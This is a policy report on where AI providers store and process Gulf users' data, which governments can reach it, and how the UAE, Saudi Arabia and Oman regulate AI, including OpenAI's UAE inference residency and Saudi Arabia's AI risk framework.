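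In the UAE, a customer who kept copies in two zones could obey an export ban and still have an intact copy. But a customer in Bahrain who followed the standard advice and spread its data across every zone in the region could still lose access to all of it. The only protection there was a copy with another provider or in another country.

AWS said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. It didn't say how many had lost data, or how many of those had been legally barred from keeping a copy abroad. Bad planning probably caused some of the losses, but localisation laws may have contributed to others.

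Keeping data abroad has its own risks in a war. When undersea cables in the Red Sea broke in September 2025, internet traffic through the Gulf slowed, and a hospital that relied entirely on servers in Europe would have been affected. That is a good reason to keep a working copy at home, but not to forbid a second copy abroad. Ukraine's parliament made this distinction in February 2022, when it changed the law to allow government data onto foreign cloud servers a week before Russia's full-scale invasion.

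Requiring a local copy but always allowing an encrypted backup abroad would keep most of the legal control and remove most of the physical risk. The hospital could hold the encryption keys itself so that the foreign host couldn't read the records. The UAE's temporary certificates gave banks something close to this, but only after the attack. The UAE is also considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Those would withstand more drone attacks, but Oman would find them much harder to afford.

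## Where do foreign AI companies store and process Gulf users' data?

Most of what people in the Gulf type into the free version of a foreign chatbot goes abroad, and they can't choose where. Organisations have more choice, at least in the UAE. Since August 2026, Emirati hospitals, banks and ministries have been able to buy a version of ChatGPT that stores their chats and runs the model inside the country. OpenAI doesn't offer this in Saudi Arabia or Oman.

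Companies offer *data residency*, which means storing a customer's content in a chosen country or region, and *inference residency*, which means also running the model on that content there. A hospital with only data residency could have its chats stored in Abu Dhabi while a model in Texas processed every question and generated every reply.

### OpenAI's offer in the UAE

OpenAI first offered data storage in Europe in February 2025. It added the UAE and eight other countries on 27 October 2025, according to updates to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). In January 2026, it introduced inference residency for ChatGPT in the United States and Europe. It extended this to the UAE in August, making the UAE the first country in the Middle East and North Africa with both storage and inference residency, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE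 enterprise users*.

The offer covers ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu (the version for universities and schools) and the API, which connects a customer's own software to OpenAI's models. A customer must have UAE storage before it can have UAE inference. Customers that bought ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's marketplace can store their content in the UAE but can get inference residency only in the United States. API customers need separate approval to choose the UAE.

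For a customer that qualifies, the main content stays in the country. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists this content as conversations, uploaded files, saved memories, images, projects and data analysis results. Backups also stay in the region. Keeping the data there suits a hospital that may not export its records, but it is also a risk after the Iranian strikes of March 2026. A customer that wants a copy outside the UAE will presumably have to make its own.

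### What can still leave

OpenAI may store logins, billing details, workspace names and settings, and usage statistics outside the UAE, because its promise to keep data in the country covers only what users put into the service and what they get back.

Some processing of the content can also happen outside the region. OpenAI's promise to keep work in the region covers only work that runs on GPUs, the specialised chips that run the model. Work on ordinary processors, including routing requests, verifying users and extracting text from PDF and Word files, may happen elsewhere.

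Text extraction could lead a hospital to break the UAE's health law, which prohibits processing patients' information abroad unless an exception applies. Suppose a doctor in Sharjah types a patient's question about lupus and pregnancy into the hospital's ChatGPT workspace. The model processes the question on chips in the UAE. If the doctor then attaches the patient's blood results as a PDF, a computer in another country may extract the text first. The hospital could avoid this by extracting the text on its own machines, but only if its staff knew about the problem.

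Web search has a similar problem because customers with UAE inference can't use OpenAI's internal search, which works offline from its own index. They can either let ChatGPT send searches to outside providers, whose own terms then apply, or go without search.

For its American and European API addresses, OpenAI promises to decrypt incoming requests inside the region, but it makes no such promise for the Emirati address.

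### The price of staying local

OpenAI charges Enterprise and Edu customers nothing extra for data residency. API customers pay a 10% surcharge for it on models released since 5 March 2026. Of the three models the API can run in the UAE, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.5 carry the surcharge, and the older GPT-5.2 does not.

The larger drawback of local processing is that it limits what the product can do. When inference residency became available in the UAE, ChatGPT customers who used it had access to only one model, GPT-5.2, from December 2025. OpenAI has since revised the list of available models at least twice.

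| 2026 | Models ChatGPT can run in the UAE | Features missing |
|---|---|---|
| End of August | GPT-5.2 | Image generation, internal search, ChatGPT Work, improved memory, GPT-Live |
| Late October | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna | The same five |
| Late November | The GPT-5.6 family | Internal search, improved memory, GPT-Live, workspace agents, dots |

ChatGPT Work lets users hand over whole projects, and GPT-Live is the newer voice system. Dots, a kind of personal assistant, and workspace agents are recent products, so their absence doesn't mean the UAE service got worse. Customers gained ChatGPT Work and image generation between October and November.

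Workspaces that require inference in the UAE can't use OpenAI's newest public models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. Enterprise customers can try these models in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, the coding tool, with processing in the United States or Europe. OpenAI released them in mid-November (Keverenge, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026), after releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

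But the delay is shrinking. At the end of August, these customers lacked GPT-5.4, which was nearly six months old. By late November, they had models up to GPT-5.6, and the oldest model they lacked, GPT-6 Astra, had been out for twelve weeks. Access is more limited for software that customers build on the API, which can't use the two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, in the UAE.

These limits depend on where the chips are, not where the customer is. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* made this explicit when GPT-6.1 Terra came out in October. A company in Dubai can therefore use the newest models at once if it needs only its storage to be local and lets the models run abroad. A property developer will probably accept that, but a hospital can't, so the organisations with the most sensitive data get the older models.

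### Who watches for misuse

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic, which can include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. A customer that wants data residency outside the United States must get approval for settings that keep its content out of the logs. The customer is then responsible for making its users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI can withdraw the settings from a customer if it needs to investigate or prevent what it calls "severe risk activity".

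ChatGPT Business is a cheaper plan that companies can buy online. OpenAI is gradually letting customers choose a storage region at checkout, but if they choose one outside the United States, it also keeps a copy of every prompt and response on American servers for a limited time, according to its *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*. A small clinic that chose a local region would therefore still have its patients' questions copied to the United States. The plan also lacks inference residency, meaning OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the model will process prompts in the chosen region.

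Keeping data in one country makes it harder for an AI company to spot misuse, but storing a second copy abroad defeats much of the purpose of local storage. Scanning chats locally and sending abroad only those that look dangerous would be a reasonable compromise, though this would require more local infrastructure and, presumably, some local staff.

### People without a contract

OpenAI offers regional storage to customers of Enterprise, Edu, ChatGPT for Healthcare and the API, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. None of these is a consumer plan. If a woman in Dubai asks ChatGPT whether she can become pregnant while taking her lupus medicine, she has no setting that would keep the question in the UAE, whether she uses the free version or pays for an individual subscription.

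OpenAI, based in San Francisco, is the controller of Gulf users' data under a clause in its privacy policy quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's American policy lets it hold consumers' data in the United States and in any other country where its affiliates and suppliers operate. Users of China's DeepSeek are in a similar position, but DeepSeek said in its privacy policy in 2025 that it stored their data in China.

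A user's data is better protected if her question goes through a UAE hospital that has bought a version of OpenAI's service that stores chats and runs the model in the country. OpenAI doesn't train on those chats by default. Hospitals in Riyadh and Muscat can't buy in-country storage and processing from OpenAI. They could perhaps choose the UAE as their region, but the data would still leave Saudi Arabia or Oman, and Oman's cloud rules require the telecoms regulator's approval before a health institution's content leaves the country.

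In late November 2026 the UAE's Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation warned employees not to enter confidential information or internal documents into public AI tools. According to Ata's *Using AI at work?*, the ministry cited a global study in which one in three employees had entered sensitive work data into such tools.

The warning makes sense, but it protects employers. The same issue of the ministry's magazine encouraged workers to have AI write them a career plan by describing their job, experience and goals, all of which is personal data. It also recommended ElevenLabs, a service with a free version that turns written reports into speech. An employee following that advice could easily upload a confidential report. In Ata's account, the ministry did not say what the companies behind public tools should do with the text they receive.

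### What the other companies offer

Microsoft has been in the UAE the longest. It opened cloud data centres in Dubai and Abu Dhabi in 2019. In October 2025 it said that, from early 2026, qualifying Emirati organisations could have their data processed in the country when they use Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to UAE customers through its Azure cloud, but the newest models usually run on a worldwide pool of machines, so data stored in the UAE may still be processed abroad. Microsoft planned to open a Saudi cloud region in 2026.

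Google started in Saudi Arabia, opening a cloud region in Dammam in 2023. Customers could use some Gemini models from there, but Google tended to release its newest models through a global service that could process a request anywhere. It also sells a version of its cloud, including Gemini, that runs on machines in the customer's own building. This could in principle keep a ministry's questions inside Oman, though few Omani organisations would want to pay for it.

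Anthropic had no regional option for the Gulf and stored customers' data in the United States. In early 2026 it began charging API customers 10% more to run its newest model only in the United States, which doesn't help customers who need processing in the Gulf. Organisations can also buy Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon, but an account in a Gulf region doesn't ensure that Claude runs there, because Amazon can send requests to other regions. xAI, which makes Grok, agreed in November 2025 to build a large data centre in Saudi Arabia with HUMAIN, the state-backed AI company, but had not promised to keep Saudi users' data there.

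The OpenAI entries in this table are current as of late November 2026. The rest show offers and announced plans as of the end of 2025. Some of these have probably improved since, because cloud companies often add regions.

| Provider | Country | Storage in the country | Model runs in the country | Consumer tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | UAE | Yes | Yes, with older models | Not covered |
| OpenAI | Saudi Arabia, Oman | No | No | Not covered |
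| Microsoft | UAE | Yes | Some Azure models; office assistant due early 2026 | Not covered |
| Microsoft | Saudi Arabia | Due 2026 | No | Not covered |
| Microsoft | Oman | No | No | Not covered |
| Google | Saudi Arabia | Yes | Possibly some older models | Not covered |
| Google | UAE, Oman | Only on the customer's own machines | Only on the customer's own machines | Not covered |
| Anthropic | All three | No | No | Not covered |
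| xAI | All three | No | No | Not covered |

The last column has the same entry in every row. Oman has only Google's expensive option, so an Omani hospital that wants a local chatbot may do better to download an open-weight model, whose parameters are published by its developer, and run it on a few of its own machines. Smaller vendors already sell something similar in the UAE. On 8 July, weeks before OpenAI's launch, Telnyx's *UAE Data Residency and AI Inference Now Live* (2026) announced local storage and model processing in Dubai.

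### Law, customers or competitors?

The companies say these products help customers meet local rules, as OpenAI did when it announced more regions in *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025). That is probably true for individual customers, but it doesn't explain why the UAE got inference residency and its neighbours didn't.

Data protection law does not appear to have driven the offer. OpenAI started in the UAE, whose federal data protection law has no regulations and no fines, rather than in Saudi Arabia, the only one of the three countries known to have penalised organisations under its national law. It also left out consumers, including users of the free version of ChatGPT, although the national laws protect consumers' data as much as companies'.

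The rules for hospitals, banks and government bodies are a better candidate because they bind OpenAI's customers. But Saudi Arabia also has strict rules for government and bank data, and the UAE's health law dates from 2019. These rules can lead a customer to insist on local processing, but they don't give OpenAI a reason to want that customer.

The evidence for customer demand is stronger. When storage launched, OpenAI named the AI company G42, the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the property developer Aldar and several universities among its Emirati users, according to Cabral, in *OpenAI rolls out free data residency service for business users*. Abu Dhabi's government also has good reason to ask where OpenAI's models run, because it plans to use them for public services. It began working with the company early in 2026, months before local inference arrived, according to Essaid (2026), in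 *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports that the emirate's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November, and that the two sides then signed agreements on government services and education.

However, OpenAI might have offered local inference in the UAE to please an investor or a host, even if few customers had asked for it. Abu Dhabi is home to Stargate UAE, the data centre project that OpenAI is helping to build, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. The UAE's population doesn't explain the choice, because Japan and the United Kingdom have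 far more people and OpenAI offers ChatGPT customers there storage but not inference.

Competition probably affected the timing of OpenAI's launch. Microsoft had announced local processing for its Emirati customers ten months earlier, and Copilot runs largely on OpenAI's models, so an Emirati ministry could have bought much the same technology from Microsoft with a stronger commitment to local processing. Telnyx's launch came too late to have prompted OpenAI's, which must have taken more than a few weeks to prepare. Evidence that OpenAI had lost an Emirati contract over where its model ran would settle the matter, but there is no public record of this.

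India offers a partial comparison. MakhanaMornings, a small business blog, reports in *OpenAI’s India inference option changes one part of the enterprise AI decision* (2026) that OpenAI began letting API customers in India run GPT-6 Luna within the country in November 2026. That model is newer than any on the UAE's list. India has an enormous number of users and developers, so a data centre project and deals with the ruling family may get a small country local processing early, but not the latest models.

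Saudi Arabia would be a better test of why OpenAI adds data regions. If OpenAI adds a Saudi region soon after Microsoft opens its own, competition will seem the likelier cause. If it waits until it has signed a large government customer in Riyadh, demand will. An SDAIA fine against a company for storing a user's health questions in the United States is an unlikely cause.

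## Which governments can reach the data?

American authorities can make an American company hand over a Gulf user's chats even if the company stores them in Abu Dhabi. Storing chats in the Gulf therefore does little to protect them from the US government. It also makes them easier for local police and security services to reach, and the three countries' data protection laws hardly restrain those agencies.

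### What each law leaves out

| | Oman | UAE (federal law) | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Outside the law: Art. 3(a) | Data held by security authorities is outside the law: Art. 2(2)(c) | Public bodies don't need consent: Art. 6(3) |
| State bodies | Outside the law when using their legal powers: Art. 3(b) | Outside the law: Art. 2(2)(a) and (b) | Covered as controllers: Art. 1 |
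| Public interest | Outside the law: Art. 3(a) | No consent needed: Art. 4(1) | Public bodies may collect, reuse and request data: Arts. 10(3), 15(3) |
| State's economic interests | Outside the law: Art. 3(c) | No separate exemption | No separate exemption |
| Criminal cases | Outside the law if investigators ask in writing: Art. 3(d) | Data held by judicial authorities is outside the law: Art. 2(2)(c) | Public bodies don't need consent for judicial purposes: Art. 6(3) |

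Oman's exemptions are the widest of the three. In Decree's translation, only the crime exemption requires a written request, and none mentions a judge. An investigator who treats a case as a matter of national security doesn't need a written request. That exemption also covers the public interest, and it applies to anyone processing data for either purpose. A company that gave someone's chats to the police could therefore argue that it acted in the public interest and that the law didn't apply.

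The exclusions in the UAE's personal data law depend mostly on who holds the data. The law covers a chat held by a private company, although Article 4 waives consent for judicial and security procedures. It doesn't apply to a copy held by the police. Companies wholly owned by the federal government or an emirate are less easily excluded, because the UAE government's text of the law includes them in its definition of an establishment.

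Saudi Arabia's law covers ministries and security agencies but gives them many exceptions. Under Article 15(3), a company may disclose personal data to a public body that requests it for security, judicial or public interest reasons. Article 9(1)(b) lets a public body restrict a person's access to her data on security grounds. Even a private company must refuse her a copy if disclosure would harm the kingdom's reputation, under Articles 9(2) and 16 of the text published by MISA. The fines in Article 36 appear to apply to private offenders, while Article 39 requires public bodies to discipline their own staff.

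Similar exceptions exist outside the Gulf. SMEX (2022), a digital rights group based in Beirut, found that the GDPR allows more grounds for limiting people's access to their own data than the original Saudi law did. The GDPR doesn't cover national security, but restrictions under it must be necessary and proportionate, and people can challenge them before independent regulators and courts. Such oversight is much weaker in the Gulf, where the data protection regulators are part of the executive.

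### How local investigators get the data

The user's phone is usually the easiest source of data. If the police unlock it, they can read every chat saved in the user's account, wherever the company's servers are.

Intercepting her internet traffic is less useful because encryption hides the text from the mobile operator. Article 5 of Oman's telecoms law also requires a court order to monitor communications, "unless there is a breach of public order or morals" or of other people's rights, according to the Telecommunications Regulatory Authority's *Telecommunications Regulatory Act & Amendments* (2015). Investigators could apply that exception to many cases.

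In Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Oman, "judicial approval" can mean approval from the prosecutors building the case. Under Article 57 of the Saudi Criminal Procedure Law, the Public Prosecutor can order the interception of letters and authorise the recording of phone calls without a judge. According to Gulf News, the prosecution says this must be for a limited period and concern a crime that has actually occurred. Emirati prosecutors can authorise similar monitoring with the attorney general's approval. Oman has told the United Nations that its Public Prosecution provides the judiciary's supervision of law enforcement, but the same office investigates and brings the charges.

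Oman's Internal Security Service can also reach data through the Cyber Defence Centre, which Royal Decree 64/2020 created under the service. The data protection law expressly preserves the centre's powers. The organisations it supervises must give it the documents and data it needs, let it examine their networks and devices, and get its approval before processing sensitive data abroad. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Internal Security Service establishes new mechanism of control over the Internet* (2020) describes these rules and concludes that the service now controls every personal phone and computer in the country.

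That conclusion goes further than the quoted rules, which apply to government agencies, private institutions within the centre's remit and other bodies that its president adds. The rules could easily cover a Muscat hospital and its chatbot, but they do not obviously cover a patient's own phone or a company in San Francisco.

Cybercrime laws determine much of what investigators look for. Oman replaced its law in June 2026 through Royal Decree 61/2026. In the new law, 33 of the 47 substantive articles cover crimes about content, according to Decree's *The Cybercrime Law of 2026* (2026). By Decree's reading, the maximum prison sentence is one year for wiping a private hospital's data and 15 years for posting misleading information during a pandemic.

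A private chat could help to prove who wrote a post and why, even though it isn't a post itself. Sex outside marriage can be a crime in all three countries, so an unmarried woman's question about whether her lupus medicine is safe in pregnancy could also be evidence against her if police read it.

### American orders

Under American law, the location of the server is largely irrelevant. In 2013 Microsoft refused to comply with a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. Congress settled it in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States.

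Investigators normally need a warrant to get the content of messages, and a judge must first find probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime. They can often get account details, such as a name or an IP address, with a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's prior approval. A company can ask the court to consider a conflict with foreign law, but the CLOUD Act's own procedure for this is available only where the other country has an agreement with the United States. At the end of 2025, only the United Kingdom and Australia had one in force.

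Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress renewed in 2024 for two years, gave American intelligence agencies a separate power to target foreigners outside the United States for foreign intelligence. It also obliged American communications companies to help. A special court approved the general procedures but not each target. The woman with lupus would be of no interest to the agencies, but an Omani diplomat might be. Oman mediated nuclear talks between the United States and Iran in 2025, so its foreign ministry has good reason to keep drafts out of an American chatbot.

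The same body of law gives Gulf users some protection from their own governments. An American provider generally can't give the content of a user's communications to a foreign government that asks for it directly. That government has to ask the US Justice Department for help, and an American judge has to approve a warrant. But the provider may choose to hand over account details. Most of this comes from a 1986 statute written for email and remote computing services, and courts have rarely had to decide how it applies to chatbots.

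### The record that worries critics

Human rights groups worry about government access to chats because Gulf courts have punished people severely for what they wrote online. Human Rights Watch reported in August 2023 that a Saudi court had sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over posts on X and activity on YouTube. His two anonymous X accounts had ten followers in total. An appeals court later replaced the death sentence with 30 years in prison.

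In 2016, the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone had tried to infect the iPhone of Ahmed Mansoor, an activist in the UAE, with the commercial spyware Pegasus. Pegasus can read messages on the phone itself, so encryption and foreign servers don't protect a user whose phone is infected. In 2018, a UAE court sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison, largely for social media posts.

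The Gulf Centre for Human Rights expects Oman's security service to use the 2026 cybercrime law against critics, as it says the service did with the old law. *New Cybercrime Law more repressive than previous one* (2026) cites Article 23, which sets a prison term of up to three years for false or malicious news intended to harm the state's prestige, and Article 32, which sets three to ten years for insulting the sultan online. The centre made this prediction only days after the law took effect.

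ToTok, a free messaging app, is the closest precedent for government access to a consumer chatbot's data. It became popular in the UAE in 2019, partly because it offered calls while the country blocked calls on WhatsApp and Skype. That December the New York Times reported, citing American officials, that Emirati intelligence was using it to follow users' conversations, movements and contacts. Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who examined the app, found no hidden malware. The app sent its own servers the data that users had allowed it to collect.

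A government that controls the operator of such an app can get its users' data without a warrant or spyware, and the same would be true of a chatbot. The Associated Press found that ToTok's only registered shareholder was Group 42, now called G42, the Abu Dhabi company that is building the Stargate UAE data centre with OpenAI. That is a reason to design the arrangement carefully, but it doesn't show that G42 can read what OpenAI's customers type, because a company can own a data centre without running the software on its servers.

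### What governments and companies reply

ToTok's co-founder, Giacomo Ziani, denied that the app spied on anyone, and the UAE's telecoms regulator said the country's laws prohibited unlawful interception. Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman confirmed the sentence in the al-Ghamdi case to Fox News in September 2023 and said he was ashamed of it. He blamed bad laws, and said he was trying to change them but couldn't tell judges to ignore them.

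Oman's transport and communications ministry said its new cybercrime law would deter cybercrime and safeguard the confidentiality of data, according to Times of Oman's *New cyberlaw to enhance Oman's digital security* (2026). Article 36 of the law makes it a crime to record, intercept or disclose private communications without authorisation, as Oman Observer's *Cyber law ensures fair use of social media* (2026) explains. This would apply to a contractor who leaked a chat, but presumably not to an officer authorised to access it.

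Companies have mostly answered with assurances that outsiders can't check. In 2021 the digital rights group Access Now and dozens of others asked Google to halt its plans for the cloud region it later opened in Dammam. Google replied that it had commissioned an independent human rights assessment and dealt with the problems the assessment identified, but it didn't publish the details.

Companies also publish counts of government requests for user data. Google, Meta and Microsoft break theirs down by country and have reported far fewer requests from Gulf states than from Germany or India. OpenAI reported about 70 requests worldwide for the second half of 2024. None of the three Gulf governments publishes a count of the requests it makes.

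Low counts of government requests are weak evidence that Gulf authorities seldom get the data, because they leave out phones that police have searched, records that local hospitals have handed over and anything obtained secretly. In 2019 American prosecutors alleged that Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, had looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015 while working for Saudi officials. Saudi police had also sent Twitter emergency requests about at least 33 of those accounts. Twitter's published figures would have included those requests but not the engineer's searches.

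### Does it matter where the chats are?

Storing an American company's chats locally exposes them to the local government, which is the usual objection to local storage. The usual argument for it is that it keeps data away from foreign governments, but that is mostly wrong here because an American court can still order the company to produce the chats. An organisation that wants this protection would need a provider outside American jurisdiction, or it could run an open-weight model on its own machines. That may suit the Omani foreign ministry, but it is a bad choice for an Omani dissident, who has more to fear from the Omani government than from the American one.

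With ordinary encryption, police who seized disks from a data centre in Abu Dhabi couldn't read them without the keys. If the provider holds the keys, though, an order to the provider gets around the encryption. Where the staff who can use the keys live then matters, because a government can arrest people on its own territory. Keeping all of those staff in California would make it harder for Emirati police to pressure the provider, but no harder for the FBI.

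Customer-held encryption keys protect stored chats from foreign governments more than from local ones. By the end of 2025 OpenAI let some enterprise customers control their own keys. If a Dubai hospital withdrew its key, OpenAI could answer an American order only with stored text that nobody at the company could read. Local police would go to the hospital for the chats instead. The model still has to read each question to answer it, so the keys protect stored chats more than live conversations. Users of the free version don't get this option, and OpenAI couldn't easily offer them keys while it also wanted to train on their chats.

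Saudi Arabia's proposed data embassies would exempt a European bank's data stored in Riyadh from Saudi orders. But the bank would rely on the Saudi state to honour that exemption, and Saudi police could still enter the building, so a sensible bank would also keep its own encryption keys.

Short retention is the only protection that works against every government, since nobody can hand over a chat that no longer exists. It also helps people who use the free version, if they delete their chats and the company then promptly erases its own copies. But a court can stop the deletion, as an American court did with its 2025 preservation order.

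## What rules have the national AI strategies produced?

The three states' AI strategies have produced much advice but very little law. The only national law written specifically for AI is an Emirati decree-law, reported on 8 December 2026, which governs federal bodies, not companies that offer chatbots to the public. Saudi Arabia has drafted a policy that would impose duties on private developers, including testing, but it does not appear to have adopted it. Oman has a circular that carries no penalties.

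### The UAE: a growth target and a charter

The UAE launched its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 in 2017 and updated it in 2023, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*. Its best-known figure is the AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in extra growth that AI could bring the economy by 2031. This estimate doesn't require companies to do anything, and it can't be checked properly because nobody will know how the economy would have grown without AI. One of the strategy's eight objectives is strong governance and effective regulation. Most of the others are about attracting talent, research and investment, or using AI in public services.

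The UAE government added a Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence in June 2024. It is addressed to anyone who develops or uses AI, and its twelve principles include privacy, transparency and human oversight. The charter has no regulator and no fines, so it does not bind Emirati or foreign companies. One principle is compliance with applicable laws, which was already required of developers.

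Two other measures have more practical effect on companies. A 2018 decree-law on "projects of future nature" lets the government issue interim licences for technologies that existing law doesn't cover. It is binding, but its purpose is to let new products in. The Dubai AI Seal verifies suppliers, which CMS says should protect buyers from "AI-washing", where companies exaggerate their use of AI. Buyers can insist on the seal, which gives suppliers a reason to get it. But it mainly checks whether a supplier is genuine, so a supplier with the seal can still sell an unsafe product.

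CMS rates the UAE's AI regulatory risk as low and lists no forthcoming AI legislation, so the government seems to have issued the December decree-law with little public warning.

### The law on AI in federal bodies

The decree-law covers federal entities, their committees, and anyone entrusted with government tasks, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities*. Private companies are otherwise exempt. A contractor that handles applications for a ministry therefore probably comes under the law for that work, but not for an app it sells to the public. A foreign developer that only supplies the model seems to be outside the law, though the ministry will need to know a good deal about the model to assess its risks.

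Much of the law permits federal bodies to use AI to perform their functions and make decisions. Statutes usually name the ministry or official who must make a decision, which left it unclear whether software could do so. The law removes that doubt without amending each statute. Federal bodies remain responsible for the result, and using AI doesn't count as delegating their powers.

AI may not exercise discretionary powers, but it can analyse a case and help prepare a recommendation. If a ministry renews a licence whenever the applicant has paid the fee and passed an inspection, software could presumably approve the renewal, because the decision requires no judgement. If the applicant asks the ministry to waive a fine because of hardship, and the ministry is free to agree or refuse, an official has to decide.

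Federal bodies must also assess and classify an AI system's risks before and during its use. Human oversight must be proportionate to the system's use, risks and autonomy. According to *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026), a body must tell the people affected when AI plays a substantive part in preparing a decision with legal consequences. They keep their existing rights to object and appeal. The law also requires federal bodies to protect data, which matters because the federal data protection law excludes government bodies.

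If the woman with lupus applies for a federal disability benefit, and software summarises her medical file and recommends a refusal, the ministry must tell her about the software's part in the decision, and she can challenge the outcome. But she has no protection under the decree-law if a free chatbot wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify and she never applies.

The weak point is that an official with many files to clear can satisfy the rule on discretion by approving every recommendation. Whether that counts as proportionate oversight depends on rules the Cabinet has yet to write. The Cabinet has left the data protection regulations unwritten since 2022, but it has a stronger motive this time because the government is about to use a lot of AI itself. On 25 November the Cabinet reviewed plans for Mira, a personal assistant for everyone who uses federal services, which is due in March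 2027. Press accounts of the decree-law mention no penalties.

### Saudi Arabia: principles and guidelines

Saudi Arabia launched its National Strategy for Data and AI in 2020. By 2030, the country aims to be among the top 15 in AI, attract about $20 billion of investment and train 20,000 specialists. Like the UAE's targets, these do not bind companies.

SDAIA has mostly written guidance so far, though it has the power to go further. Under Council of Ministers Resolution 292, it is responsible for developing policies, standards and controls for AI and monitoring compliance with them, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker*. Its AI Ethics Principles, dated September 2023, cover fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability. The generative AI guidelines that followed in 2024 aren't binding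 either, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, which adds that the kingdom has no AI-specific law and has announced no formal process to enact one. The draft Global AI Hub Law, despite its name, is about data embassies.

In September 2026 Abdulrahman Al-Habib, SDAIA's senior adviser on AI governance, said Saudi Arabia had developed more than 12 tools for regulating AI, as reported in Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Most of the published tools are only advisory.

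Saudi Arabia's media principles of November 2026 are a recent example. The eight principles call for disclosure of synthetic content and advise against treating generative AI as an authoritative source, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia sets out AI principles for media* (2026). They are aimed at people who produce media, and Arab News reports no penalty for ignoring them. A foreign chatbot company isn't obviously a media producer, so the principles probably don't apply to it directly. The advice about authoritative sources would be useful to people who ask a chatbot about their medicine, but they may not see it.

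### How the Saudi risk framework works

The most detailed Saudi document is the National AI Risk Management Framework, which SDAIA launched on 14 July 2026. Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) says it is meant to "guide" government and private entities, and the news site Akhbaar24 also describes it as a guidance reference. According to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, it covers all public and private organisations in the kingdom and lists large language models among the systems of most concern. A foreign company with no Saudi office is hard to describe as an organisation in the kingdom, but the US International Trade Administration's *National AI Risk Management Framework Released* told American AI companies to study the draft, and specifically mentioned those that offer large language models.

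An organisation starts by describing the system, its permitted uses and the points where a human must check it. It then lists what could go wrong and scores each risk from 1 to 4 for likelihood and from 1 to 4 for impact. On the likelihood scale, 1 means a chance of less than 1% a year, 2 means 1–10%, 3 means 10–50%, and 4 means 50% or more. Impact runs from low to catastrophic. Multiplying the two gives the risk level:

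| Score | Risk level |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Low |
| 3–6 | Medium |
| 8–12 | High |
| 16 | Catastrophic |

Suppose a clinic in Riyadh is adding a chatbot for patients and worries that the chatbot will give dangerous advice about lupus drugs in pregnancy. If the clinic puts the chance at 20% a year and the impact at "high", each scores 3, and the total of 3 × 3 = 9 is a high risk. The clinic can stop the chatbot from discussing medicines, have a pharmacist check the answers, shift some of the risk to the supplier by contract, or accept the risk if it falls within the clinic's own limits. The clinic then scores the risk again and decides whether to launch.

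This is a sensible exercise for a clinic, but the scoring gives too little weight to rare disasters. A catastrophic harm with a 0.9% chance of happening each year scores 1 × 4 = 4, which is only a medium risk. SDAIA's worked example gives the same rating to all eight risks of a government agency using a language model to draft memos and meeting summaries. A catastrophic harm reaches the top level only when it has at least a 50% chance of happening within a year. With a model that might help someone attack a desalination plant, most of the worry is about outcomes that are unlikely in any given year. An organisation can set stricter limits, but the framework doesn't require it to.

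The framework also sets no model-testing rules or performance benchmarks. Its last phase includes a system for detecting, reporting and escalating incidents and finding their cause. Gowling WLG doesn't mention a duty to notify SDAIA, so the reporting appears to be internal.

The framework could still gain some force. Gowling WLG expects the framework's accountability principles to influence future enforcement and liability decisions. If the clinic's chatbot harmed a patient, a lawyer could ask why the clinic hadn't followed the national method. This risk is much greater for organisations in Saudi Arabia than for a developer in San Francisco.

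### The Saudi draft that could bind developers

SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy, open for consultation from 3 April to 3 May 2026, goes further than the framework. It applies to public bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications in the kingdom. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) says the draft sorts systems into critical, high, limited and low risk. Some applications would need registration, and high-risk systems would face audits. Companies could also earn ethics labels and have products tested and certified in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting for trials.

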